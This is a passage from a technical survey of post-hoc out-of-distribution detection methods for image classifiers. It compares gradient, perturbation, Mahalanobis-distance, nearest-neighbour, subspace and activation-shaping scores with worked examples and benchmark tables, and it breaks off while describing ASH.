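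Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on an ImageNet-1K classifier with four OOD sets of plants and animals, scenes and textures. Its average AUROC was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for the energy score and 79.3% for the softmax score. The feature factor alone reached 74.7% and the output factor alone 81.7%, so their product was better than either. Using gradients from all the network's weights lowered the average to 81.1%.

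The method depends on familiar pictures having both peaked outputs and large features. Training directly encourages the peaked outputs, but it is less obvious why the features should be large. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) notes that it is still unclear why OOD data produce smaller gradients.

Zhang and colleagues later ran these methods under a common protocol (AUROC in %):

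| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 88.03 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Temperature scaling alone | 88.09 | **83.69** | **77.14** | 87.56 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 80.27 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
| Generalized ODIN (retrained) | **89.12** | 77.28 | 70.77 | 85.51 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 | 72.75 | 72.96 | **90.25** |

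ODIN and GradNorm beat softmax on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets but scored below it on all three near-OOD tests. GradNorm performed close to chance on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling alone did slightly better than softmax throughout, which suggests that ODIN's change to the input caused its lower near-OOD scores, although ODIN and temperature scaling may have used different temperatures.

### Pushing confidence down instead

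Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Familiar pictures often already have a top probability near 100%, so ODIN can barely raise it. The top probability of a near-OOD picture has more room to rise, so ODIN makes the picture look more familiar.

PRO searches for a slightly changed version of the image on which the classifier has low confidence. It takes up to seven small steps against the gradient of the confidence score and keeps the lowest score it finds, including the original image's score. Attackers use similar steps to fool detectors, but PRO uses them to find images whose high confidence drops sharply after a tiny change. It works with several softmax-based scores, including the maximum softmax probability and GEN.

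The argument for PRO is that training stabilises the score around familiar pictures but not elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prove part of this for networks trained to resist worst-case changes to the input. If the average loss under such changes is below $\mathcal{E}$, the top probability's lowest value near a familiar picture averages more than $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. For example, a loss of 0.5 guarantees an average of more than 60%. The proof doesn't cover how far the scores of unfamiliar pictures fall, which they measured by experiment.

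PRO's account is hard to reconcile with ODIN's. To a first approximation, a step down lowers the log probability by as much as a step up would raise it. If familiar pictures have larger gradients, as ODIN assumes, a step down should also lower their log probability more. Part of the disagreement may come from the shape of softmax. In a two-class classifier, reducing the gap between the logits from 6 to 5 lowers the top probability by only 0.4 points, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers it by 23 points. Confident pictures therefore look stable even if their logits move as much as those of other pictures. But changing every picture's logit gap equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so this can't explain an improvement in AUROC. The rest of the disagreement may come from PRO's repeated steps, which go beyond the first-order approximation, and from the two papers' different test sets.

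PRO's gains also vary from network to network. These are near-OOD AUROCs in %, averaged over two test sets for each classifier:

| Classifier | Softmax | Softmax + PRO | GEN | GEN + PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.0 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (LRR) | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (AugMix) | 91.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
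| ImageNet-1K, ordinary | 76.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |

The two robust networks come from a public ranking of classifiers that perform well under corruptions such as noise. PRO helped one of them considerably and the other hardly at all. The AugMix network with GEN alone was almost as good as the best combination with PRO, so choosing a different network helped about as much as perturbing the input.

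The improvement was larger in FPR95, although the convention is again unclear. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 pictures, PRO lowered GEN's FPR95 from 59% to 37%. Chen and colleagues chose the step size and number of steps using OOD validation data. For the CIFAR classifiers, that data came from TinyImageNet, which also supplied one of the two near-OOD test sets, though with different classes.

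PRO did little to improve detection on ImageNet-1K because its perturbation lowered the scores of in-distribution images as well as out-of-distribution ones. Chen and colleagues found that the drop for in-distribution images grew with the number of classes.

### Disturbing the network instead of the picture

A detector can also leave the input alone and disturb the network. Constantinou and colleagues (2026) do this with transformers, networks whose attention heads control how information moves between parts of the input. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes the method. It switches off random sets of heads and measures how far the network's final feature vector moves. With $m$ sets of heads, the score is

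$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \hat h_j(x) - \hat h(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat h$ is the normal feature vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat h_j$ is the scaled vector with the $j$-th set switched off. A familiar input should move less and so get a higher score.

Balachandran tested an extended version that replaces the average with 77 measurements of the network's response. After correcting a test whose supposedly OOD class had been in the training data, he compared this version with a simple distance to the training data, measured in the undisturbed features. On scanned documents, with one class at a time held out of training, the extended detector had AUROCs of 82% to 91%, and the simple distance had AUROCs of 86% to 94%. The simple distance was better for three of the four classes.

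The responses did contain useful information, since a linear classifier trained with labelled OOD examples separated the same documents with AUROCs of 96% to 99%. The difficulty was finding the informative pattern using in-distribution data alone. These results concern the extended version, so they are only indirect evidence against the original score.

### The cost of extra passes

Plain softmax and last-layer GradNorm need one forward pass per picture. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which typically takes at least as long as a forward pass. PRO with seven steps needs eight forward and seven backward passes, which must run in order because each step starts from the previous result. Attention masking needs no backward passes, but Balachandran's 25 sets of heads require 26 forward passes, which can run in parallel. Backward passes also require access to the network's weights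 and more memory for intermediate activations.

On large classifiers, this computation has improved detection only slightly. PRO's best near-OOD AUROC for the ordinary ImageNet-1K network was 77.7%, using the entropy of the softmax output as the score. Entropy without PRO reached 77.4% with a single forward pass.

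## How is distance from the training data measured in the penultimate features?

A detector can also measure how far a picture's penultimate features lie from those of the training pictures. One example is the simple distance that mostly beat the attention-masking detector on Balachandran's scanned documents. Distances can use information that is lost in the logits. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits. However, someone has to run the training pictures through the network once and store a summary of their features, which a user without the training data cannot do.

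### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Every class has its own centre, but all the clouds have the same shape. The setup therefore needs one mean per class and a single covariance matrix:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top ,$$

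where $h_i$ are the penultimate features of training picture $i$, $N_c$ is the number of training pictures in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The OOD score of a new picture is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

$$\min_c d_c(h), \qquad d_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance whitens the features, so distance in each direction is measured in standard deviations of the training data. An offset of two units from the mean adds 4 to the squared distance if the variance in that direction is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 4.

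The case for Gaussian clouds comes from the softmax layer. Up to a constant, the log density of class $c$ at $h$ is

$$-\tfrac12 d_c(h) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;-\; \tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h .$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. The rest has the form $w_c\cdot h + b_c$, with $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to the kind of last layer that classifiers have. But having such a layer doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, because softmax can also separate features of other shapes. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they show that assigning each picture to its closest class mean gives about the same accuracy as softmax.

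The distance includes the cancelled term, which the logits lack. In Morteza and Li's example of two classes on a line, with means 2 and −2, the linear logits make a remote point at $x = 10$ look more familiar than a class centre. The point's squared distance to the nearest mean is 64, so the Mahalanobis score flags it as out-of-distribution.

The original method had two more steps. Like ODIN, it changed the input slightly, here to reduce the distance. It also computed distances at several layers and combined them in a weighted sum. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the steps contributed as follows (in %, with FPR95 as the share of house numbers accepted):

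| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 13.5 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features only | 45.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis with input change | 7.7 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6 | 99.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the steps that need tuning, and the tuning used 1,000 images from the OOD set itself. When Lee and colleagues tuned on adversarial images instead, the full method's FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%, and for a CIFAR-100 classifier it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. In the comparison by Winkens and colleagues, the same detector did much better on house numbers than on near-OOD pictures. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), researchers have since moved to the version that uses only the penultimate features, which has no settings to tune.

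### Subtracting what all classes share

A distance adds up deviations in every direction, whether or not a direction has anything to do with the classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, argue that this is why the Mahalanobis score often fails on near-OOD inputs. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

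$$\min_c \bigl[d_c(h) - d_0(h)\bigr], \qquad d_0(h) = (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. Apart from constants, this relative Mahalanobis score compares how likely the features are under the best-fitting class with how likely they are under the training data in general.

An example with two features shows the effect. Suppose two equally common classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and within each class the variance is 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. When the classes are pooled, the variance along the first axis rises to 10, because the distance between the means adds 9, while the variance along the second axis stays at 4.

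| Point | Distance to closest class | Distance to all data | Relative score | Top softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.50 |
| (3, 6) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 | 1.00 |
| (12, 0) | 81 | 14.4 | 66.6 | 1.00 |

The plain distance is 9 for both (0, 0) and (3, 6). The first point lies halfway between the classes and is typical of neither. The second matches the centre of one class on the first axis and is unusual only on the second, where the two classes don't differ. If the second axis reflected brightness, a familiar object in a very bright photograph could land there. The point's deviation of $6^2/4 = 9$ on that axis appears in both distances and cancels, so the point has the same relative score as the class centre.

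In this example the logits don't depend on the second axis either, but the relative score still improves on them. It flags (12, 0), which lies far beyond the class centre, even though the top class probability there is nearly 100%. However, (3, 60), which is thirty standard deviations out along the second axis, would also score −0.9. The relative score can therefore miss an input that is very unusual in a way unrelated to the classes.

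Ren and colleagues found a similar division in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD data. They split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The CIFAR-10 images had larger average distances only along the 120 directions with the most variance. Along the other directions, the two datasets had similar distances, and random variation there obscured the difference. In a simulation with 1,024 features, only one of which separated in-distribution from OOD points, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 83% and the relative score reached 100%.

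For networks trained from scratch, the near-OOD AUROCs were (in %):

| Training data | OOD data | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 74.9 | **81.0** |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 88.5 | **89.7** |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | DNA from 60 other classes | 66.5 | 53.1 | **69.0** |

The relative score improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance, but on images it beat plain softmax by less than one point. Subtracting the distance to all the training data helped more when that distance was a poor detector by itself. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, its AUROC was only 52.9%, close to chance. With CIFAR-10 it was 83.8%, and subtracting it helped much less.

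One can instead keep only the most useful directions, but this requires choosing how many. On the CIFAR-100 network, keeping 76 worked best and gave an AUROC of 79.7%, slightly below the relative score's.

The relative score's advantage also disappeared on some stronger networks. On a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% against CIFAR-10 and the relative score 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning turns most features into ones that distinguish classes, leaving less for the relative score to cancel. But with more training on the DNA network, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% as the classifier's accuracy rose, while the relative score improved.

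### When features vary too much in length

The Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and poorly on others that classify at least as accurately. Müller and Hein compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs from which researchers removed pictures showing ImageNet-1K classes. The FPR95, here the share of OOD pictures accepted, was 31.3% for a vision transformer trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. It was 58.2% for SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

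The explanation is the feature norm, the length of the penultimate feature vector. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their squared length would average $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and in high dimensions it would rarely be far from that average. For example, standard Gaussian vectors with 1,024 coordinates, the number of features in SwinV2-B, are about 32 long, with 95% between 30.6 and 33.4. The lengths in SwinV2-B varied much more than they would under its fitted Gaussians, both between classes and within them. They also had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a Gaussian. In the augreg transformer, the lengths were roughly as expected.

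The assumption that all classes share one covariance also failed. Müller and Hein measured the difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, as a fraction of the shared variance, and averaged the squared difference over all directions and classes. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about half. For the augreg transformer it was 0.05, a typical difference of about a fifth.

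An example with one feature shows how this distorts the score. Suppose class A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 49, which is 25. An input with the value 0 is ten of A's standard deviations from A's mean, but its squared distance under the shared variance is only $100/25 = 4$. A member of B with the value 54 is just two of B's standard deviations from B's mean, but its squared distance is $196/25 = 7.8$. The score would therefore flag the member of B before the input at 0, which has no activation.

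SwinV2-B showed the same problem when Müller and Hein multiplied the features of all NINCO pictures by a constant and left the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector caught every NINCO picture when they doubled the features, but accepted every one when they halved the features or reduced them to zero. Inputs with weak activations could therefore be accepted as in-distribution, which also helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors miss some simple synthetic images, such as a plain black square.

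Short feature vectors are not a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. GradNorm and several other methods rely on familiar pictures having larger features, but in many of the networks that Müller and Hein examined, NINCO's photographs had longer feature vectors than ImageNet's. The short ones came mainly from noise images.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, discards the length. It replaces every feature vector with

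$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

estimates the class means and the covariance from these normalised vectors, and normalises each test picture in the same way. In SwinV2-B, this brought the distribution of the features closer to a Gaussian and reduced the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also spread more evenly. At a threshold accepting 95% of ID pictures, the rejected ones came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634. Purely random rejections would have touched roughly 900.

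On 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD test sets, normalising the features lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It helped on 41 of the 44 networks, and on 30 of them Mahalanobis++ was the best of the detectors compared. On NINCO alone, the average fell from 53.8% to 42.9%, and for SwinV2-B it fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalising improved the relative Mahalanobis score less, from 41.8% to 38.9% over all five sets.

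The exceptions support the explanation. Two of the three networks that did worse with normalising were augreg transformers, whose feature lengths needed no correction. Normalising raised the base-size one's FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%. Another network, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights and differing only in its fine-tuning settings, classified slightly better, but its FPR95 with the plain Mahalanobis score was 54.2%, more than double the first network's, and normalising cut it to 38.2%.

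With SwinV2-B, the energy score did better than Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet-1K. The energy score accepted 47.8% of the OOD pictures, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 62.0%. Normalising the features still helped, since the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 81.4%.

### Neural collapse and the other class distances

The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the closest class and ignores the rest. A theory of how trained features arrange themselves suggests that the others are informative too. Papyan and colleagues observed that when training continues long after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the penultimate features approach a simple geometric pattern, which they called neural collapse. It has four parts:

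1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means end up equally far from their common centre and equally far from one another. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.
3. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean, measured from the centre.
4. The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the closest class mean.

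Real networks only approach this state. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use a relaxed version of the first part together with the second. If a familiar picture sits near its own class mean and all the means are equally far apart, one of its class distances is small and all the others are large and similar. The distances therefore have a high variance across classes. For unfamiliar pictures, Kim and Yoon observed a less distinct minimum and a lower variance. They add this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score, here written so that a high value means familiar:

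$$S_{\text{MahaVar}} = -\min_c d_c(\hat h) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(\hat h)\bigr].$$

Suppose one picture has distances of 10, 50, 50, 50 and 50 to five classes, and another has distances of 10, 30, 30, 30 and 30. Mahalanobis++ can't separate them because it uses only the smallest distance. The variances of the distances are 256 and 64, so adding $\alpha = 0.05$ times the variance to the negative of the smallest distance gives scores of 2.8 and −6.8.

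The geometry also shows what the variance measures. Take ordinary Euclidean distances and assume that the class means form the exact pattern above, at distance $R$ from a centre at the origin. For a feature vector of length 1, the squared distance to class $c$ is $1 + R^2 - 2\,\hat h\cdot\mu_c$, and only the last part differs between classes. Because the means are evenly spread, the variance across $C$ classes works out as

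$$\mathrm{Var}_c\,\lVert \hat h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\lVert P\hat h\rVert^2 ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace spanned by the class means. The variance is thus a measure of how much of the feature vector lies in the directions that distinguish the classes. An unfamiliar picture can be as close to a class mean as a familiar one and still have a larger part of its features outside that subspace. Kim and Yoon checked 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes, and in all of them familiar pictures had the larger share inside the subspace on average.

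MahaVar improved modestly on Mahalanobis++. Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers and five OOD sets, AUROC was 80.2% for the plain Mahalanobis score, 87.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 88.6% for MahaVar. On the two near-OOD sets, MahaVar improved on Mahalanobis++ by 1.4 points on NINCO and 1.5 on SSB-hard. The variance alone reached only 59.9%, so it can supplement the closest distance but not replace it.

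MahaVar helped least on the network with too few features for evenly spaced class means. Spacing $C$ means evenly takes at least $C-1$ dimensions, and the vision transformer in the test had 768 features for 1,000 classes. It gained 0.3 points of AUROC, while the two networks with enough features gained 1.2 each. MahaVar also reintroduces a setting to tune, $\alpha$, which Kim and Yoon set between 0.05 and 0.1 using OOD validation images. Raising it to 0.2 on a ResNet-50 cut the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%.

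The same experiments suggest that the covariance matrix matters less than the normalisation. Replacing Mahalanobis distances with Euclidean distances to the class means lowered average AUROC by only 0.4 points, to 87.4%.

### Comparing with individual training pictures

A detector can also do without class means. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a classifier's features and rejected the hypothesis of a Gaussian distribution for every class. Their method, usually called KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It normalises all feature vectors to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training picture as the OOD score:

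$$r_k(x) = \lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)}\rVert .$$

The squared distance between vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so KNN compares only directions. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. A larger $k$ makes the score depend less on a single odd training image, but the $k$-th neighbour may then lie outside a small cluster of similar images.

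On a CIFAR-10 classifier and five OOD sets, none of them near-OOD, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 38.0% for energy. KNN's rate also varied less across the sets. The Mahalanobis score accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of the scene photographs in Places365, while KNN accepted 28% and 48%.

The two methods in this comparison differed in their features as well as their distance measure, because KNN used normalised features and the Mahalanobis score did not. Sun and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distances work poorly in the ordinary features of a standard classifier. When Müller and Hein normalised the features for both methods, the Mahalanobis score had a lower average FPR95 than KNN on all 44 of their ImageNet networks. Much of KNN's original advantage may therefore have come from discarding the feature norm rather than from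 dropping the Gaussian assumption. On CIFAR-10, however, Kim and Yoon found that KNN did better, with an average AUROC of 91.8% against 90.8% for Mahalanobis++, the Mahalanobis score with normalised features.

Nearest-neighbour detection works better when training produces compact classes. Supervised contrastive learning does this by pulling together the features of pictures from the same class and pushing apart those from different classes. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, KNN accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures, while a Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5%. Detection is then no longer purely post-hoc, since the network needs special training.

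NNGuide, by Park and colleagues, weights the energy score by the cosine similarity between a picture's features and those of its nearest training pictures. A picture with large logits is therefore rated less familiar if its features point in an unusual direction. On the 44 networks, NNGuide had an average FPR95 of 44.8%, better than KNN (48.9%) or energy (53.0%).

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines the KNN distance with a Mahalanobis distance computed from the smallest and largest values entering each activation layer. It transforms these values to look more Gaussian, then measures the distance to a single mean for all the training images, after adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to stabilise its inverse. The final score is the sum of a log density based on this distance and $-\sqrt{n}\log r_k$, where $r_k$ is the KNN distance and $n$ the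 number of features. The extreme values restore some of the information about magnitude that KNN discards by normalising.

They helped mostly with far-OOD data (average AUROC in %):

| Classifier | KNN, near-OOD | COMBOOD, near-OOD | KNN, far-OOD | COMBOOD, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6 | **91.1** | 93.0 | **94.6** |
| CIFAR-100 | **80.2** | 78.8 | 82.4 | **85.9** |

On CIFAR-100, the extremes alone had a near-OOD AUROC of only 70.8%. COMBOOD has no adjustable weights for its two parts, so it cannot reduce the influence of the weaker one.

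### Features outside the main subspace

When a network has more features than classes, some changes to the features leave every logit unchanged because they lie in the null space of the last layer's weight matrix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that scores computed only from the logits cannot detect these changes. The NuSA score, which measures only how much of the feature vector lies outside the null space, reached an AUROC of 95.5% on photographs of textures with an ImageNet-1K classifier, better than the logit and softmax scores in the comparison.

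ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, uses a related but broader idea. Training features vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a picture with large values in the quiet directions is suspicious. The setup and scoring work as follows:

1. Shift the features so that the last layer's offsets $b_k$ disappear from the formula for the logits.
2. Find the directions in which the training features are largest, using an eigendecomposition, and keep the top $D$ of them as the principal subspace.
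3. For a new picture, remove the part of the features inside this subspace. The remainder is the residual $r$.
4. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$ to get the logit of a made-up extra class, which stands for "unfamiliar".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, and use the probability of the extra class as the OOD score.

The constant is the average maximum logit in training divided by the average residual length, so the virtual logit is on average as large as the real maximum. Without this step, it could be too small to affect softmax or so large that it overwhelmed the real logits. The resulting score ranks pictures in the same way as

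$$\alpha\lVert r\rVert - \log\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is the scaled residual plus the energy. Picture A from the earlier examples, with logits (12, 8, 8), has a log-sum-exp of 12.04. If its virtual logit is 12, the extra class gets a probability of 49%. Another picture with the same logits but a residual one-third longer would have a virtual logit of 16 and a probability of 98%. Energy alone would give the two the same score.

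In ViM, the residual and the logits each cover a weakness of the other. The residual doesn't indicate which class a picture resembles, and Wang and colleagues found it weaker than the logits on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs that requires fine distinctions. On one ImageNet-1K network and four OOD sets, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9%, while the best other method averaged 86.6%.

When a network has fewer features than classes, the null-space argument usually doesn't apply, because the logits can determine the features completely. ViM can still be used, since the principal subspace depends on how the training features vary and not on the last layer's weights. Wang and colleagues tested ViM on three transformers and three convolutional networks.

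NECO, by Ammar and colleagues, is based on neural collapse. It projects the features onto their principal subspace and divides the projection's length by that of the full feature vector. A ratio near 1 suggests that the image resembles the training data. Some versions also multiply the ratio by the maximum logit. If the principal subspace coincided with the span of the class means, the squared ratio would be the quantity $\lVert P\hat h\rVert^2$ in the variance formula above, so NECO and MahaVar's variance term measure nearly the same thing. ViM and NECO fit a single subspace to all classes, while some newer methods fit one to each class.

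### What the methods store and what they gain

How much memory a method needs depends mainly on whether it stores statistics or individual training pictures. The table gives the approximate memory for a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.28 million pictures of ImageNet-1K, at four bytes per number, and the average FPR95 across the 44 networks that Müller and Hein tested. The near-OOD column covers NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD values are calculated from the published averages.

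| Method | What it stores | Memory | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | nothing | 0 | 65.6 | 44 |
| Energy | nothing | 0 | 64.0 | 46 |
| Mahalanobis | class means, one covariance | 25 MB | 62.5 | 29 |
| Mahalanobis++ | class means, one covariance | 25 MB | **52.9** | **23** |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus one overall mean and covariance | 42 MB | 58.8 | 30 |
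| Relative Mahalanobis++ | the same, plus one overall mean and covariance | 42 MB | 53.3 | 29 |
| KNN | all training features | 10.5 GB | 69.5 | 35 |
| NNGuide | training features | up to 10.5 GB | 63.9 | 32 |
| ViM | principal or residual directions | up to 17 MB | 62.7 | 28 |
| NECO | principal directions | up to 17 MB | 59.9 | 37 |

MahaVar needs the same 25 MB as Mahalanobis++, because both compute the distance to every class. COMBOOD needs KNN's stored features and a very small covariance matrix. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 512 features from a ResNet-18, KNN's memory falls to about 100 MB.

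Most of these methods improve far-OOD detection much more than near-OOD detection. ViM has a far-OOD error rate of 28%, compared with 46% for energy, but its near-OOD rate is 62.7%, compared with 64.0%. On SwinV2-B, adding the residual cut the error on iNaturalist from 14% to 2% but raised it on NINCO from 38% to 50%. The relative score tends to do the reverse, as the two-feature example suggests. Before normalisation, it improves near-OOD detection and slightly worsens far-OOD detection. After normalisation, it no longer helps with near-OOD pictures, and it accepts 29% of far-OOD pictures, compared with 23% for Mahalanobis++.

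The extra computation is small for every method except nearest neighbours. For the ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score takes about 6 million multiplications per picture, while the network itself takes roughly 4 billion. Wang and colleagues say ViM takes about as much computation as the last layer. An exact KNN search compares the picture with every stored vector, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications. Approximate search avoids most of these comparisons, and Sun and colleagues note that it can take milliseconds even with billions of stored pictures. Rajasekaran and colleagues measured an average of 5.4 milliseconds per picture for COMBOOD on a ResNet-50, counting only the slower of its two parts because they can run in parallel.

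## Why does clipping, pruning or rescaling activations help some networks and ruin others?

Detectors such as ReAct, ASH and SCALE alter the penultimate features before they become logits, while DICE alters the last layer's weights. All four then compute the energy score, defined here as the log-sum-exp of the logits, so a high value indicates a familiar input. They work very well on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but two of them do worse than guessing on one widely used transformer.

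ResNet-50's penultimate features are all zero or positive, which matters for all four methods. This is because the network's last block ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The network then pools the result by averaging each of 2,048 channels over a 7 × 7 grid of image positions.

### Clipping the largest activations

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the average activation of each feature on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. On ImageNet pictures, the averages were nearly the same for all features. On unfamiliar pictures they varied widely, and some were very high. A few such spikes can produce a large logit even if the other features respond weakly. ReAct caps every feature at a threshold $c$:

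$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c).$$

Sun and colleagues set the cap $c$ at the 90th percentile of activations on in-distribution data, which was 1.00 for the ResNet-50. They tested on plants, textures and two sets of scenes, none of them near-OOD. ReAct lowered the energy score's average FPR95, here the share of OOD pictures accepted, from 58.4% to 31.4%. Too low a cap also removes the signal from in-distribution pictures. At the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 74.6%, worse than with no cap. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered classification accuracy by 1.3 points, but an operator can avoid this by taking the label from the unclipped features.

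The theoretical argument for ReAct treats familiar activations as normally distributed, with negative values set to zero, and unfamiliar ones as more variable and skewed towards high values. Clipping then removes more from the unfamiliar activations on average. The proof that clipping also lowers the logits more for unfamiliar inputs requires each class's weights to have a positive sum. Adding the same constant to all the weights can ensure this, but it raises every logit equally, which changes the energy though not the class probabilities. The proof therefore covers a slightly different score from the one in the main experiments, where ReAct worked without the adjustment.

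It is less clear why unfamiliar pictures cause spikes. Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using means and variances from the training data. When they used the statistics of a batch of OOD pictures instead, the spikes disappeared and AUROC on the plant photographs rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. This can't be used as a detector, because it requires already knowing that the batch is OOD. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations on OOD pictures, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

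### Keeping only the useful weights

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, removed weights from the last layer instead. They measured how much feature $i$ usually contributes to class $k$ by multiplying its weight by its average activation on the training data:

$$V_{ki} = w_{ki}\,\mathbb{E}[h_i].$$

DICE keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. With 70% of the weights removed, the ResNet-50's average FPR95 on the same four OOD sets was 34.8%.

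Sun and Li attribute the improvement to reduced noise. If the contributions to a logit are independent, removing some of them lowers the logit's variance by the sum of their variances. But this holds whichever contributions are removed, and it holds for in-distribution images too. Removing 70% of the weights at random gave an FPR95 of 76.3%, much worse than keeping them all.

DICE's success must therefore depend on which weights it removes. On a CIFAR-100 network, the average gap between the top logits of familiar and unfamiliar pictures was 6.7 before pruning and between 7.3 and 8.0 afterwards, so pruning reduced the noise without any loss of signal. DICE also ranks contributions by their signed value, so it first removes the weights that usually lower a class's logit the most. These contributions varied especially widely on unfamiliar pictures. Ordinary pruning by magnitude keeps large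 negative weights, and it lowered FPR95 only to 52.8%.

### Pruning and rescaling

ASH goes further and discards most of a picture's activations. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe three versions. All of them set the activations below a chosen percentile to zero. ASH-P leaves the others unchanged, ASH-B replaces them with a single constant, and ASH-S multiplies them by a factor that depends on the picture:

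$$h'_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h_i \le t,\\ e^{r} h_i & \text{if } h_i > t, \end{cases} \qquad r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{h_j > t} h_j} .$$

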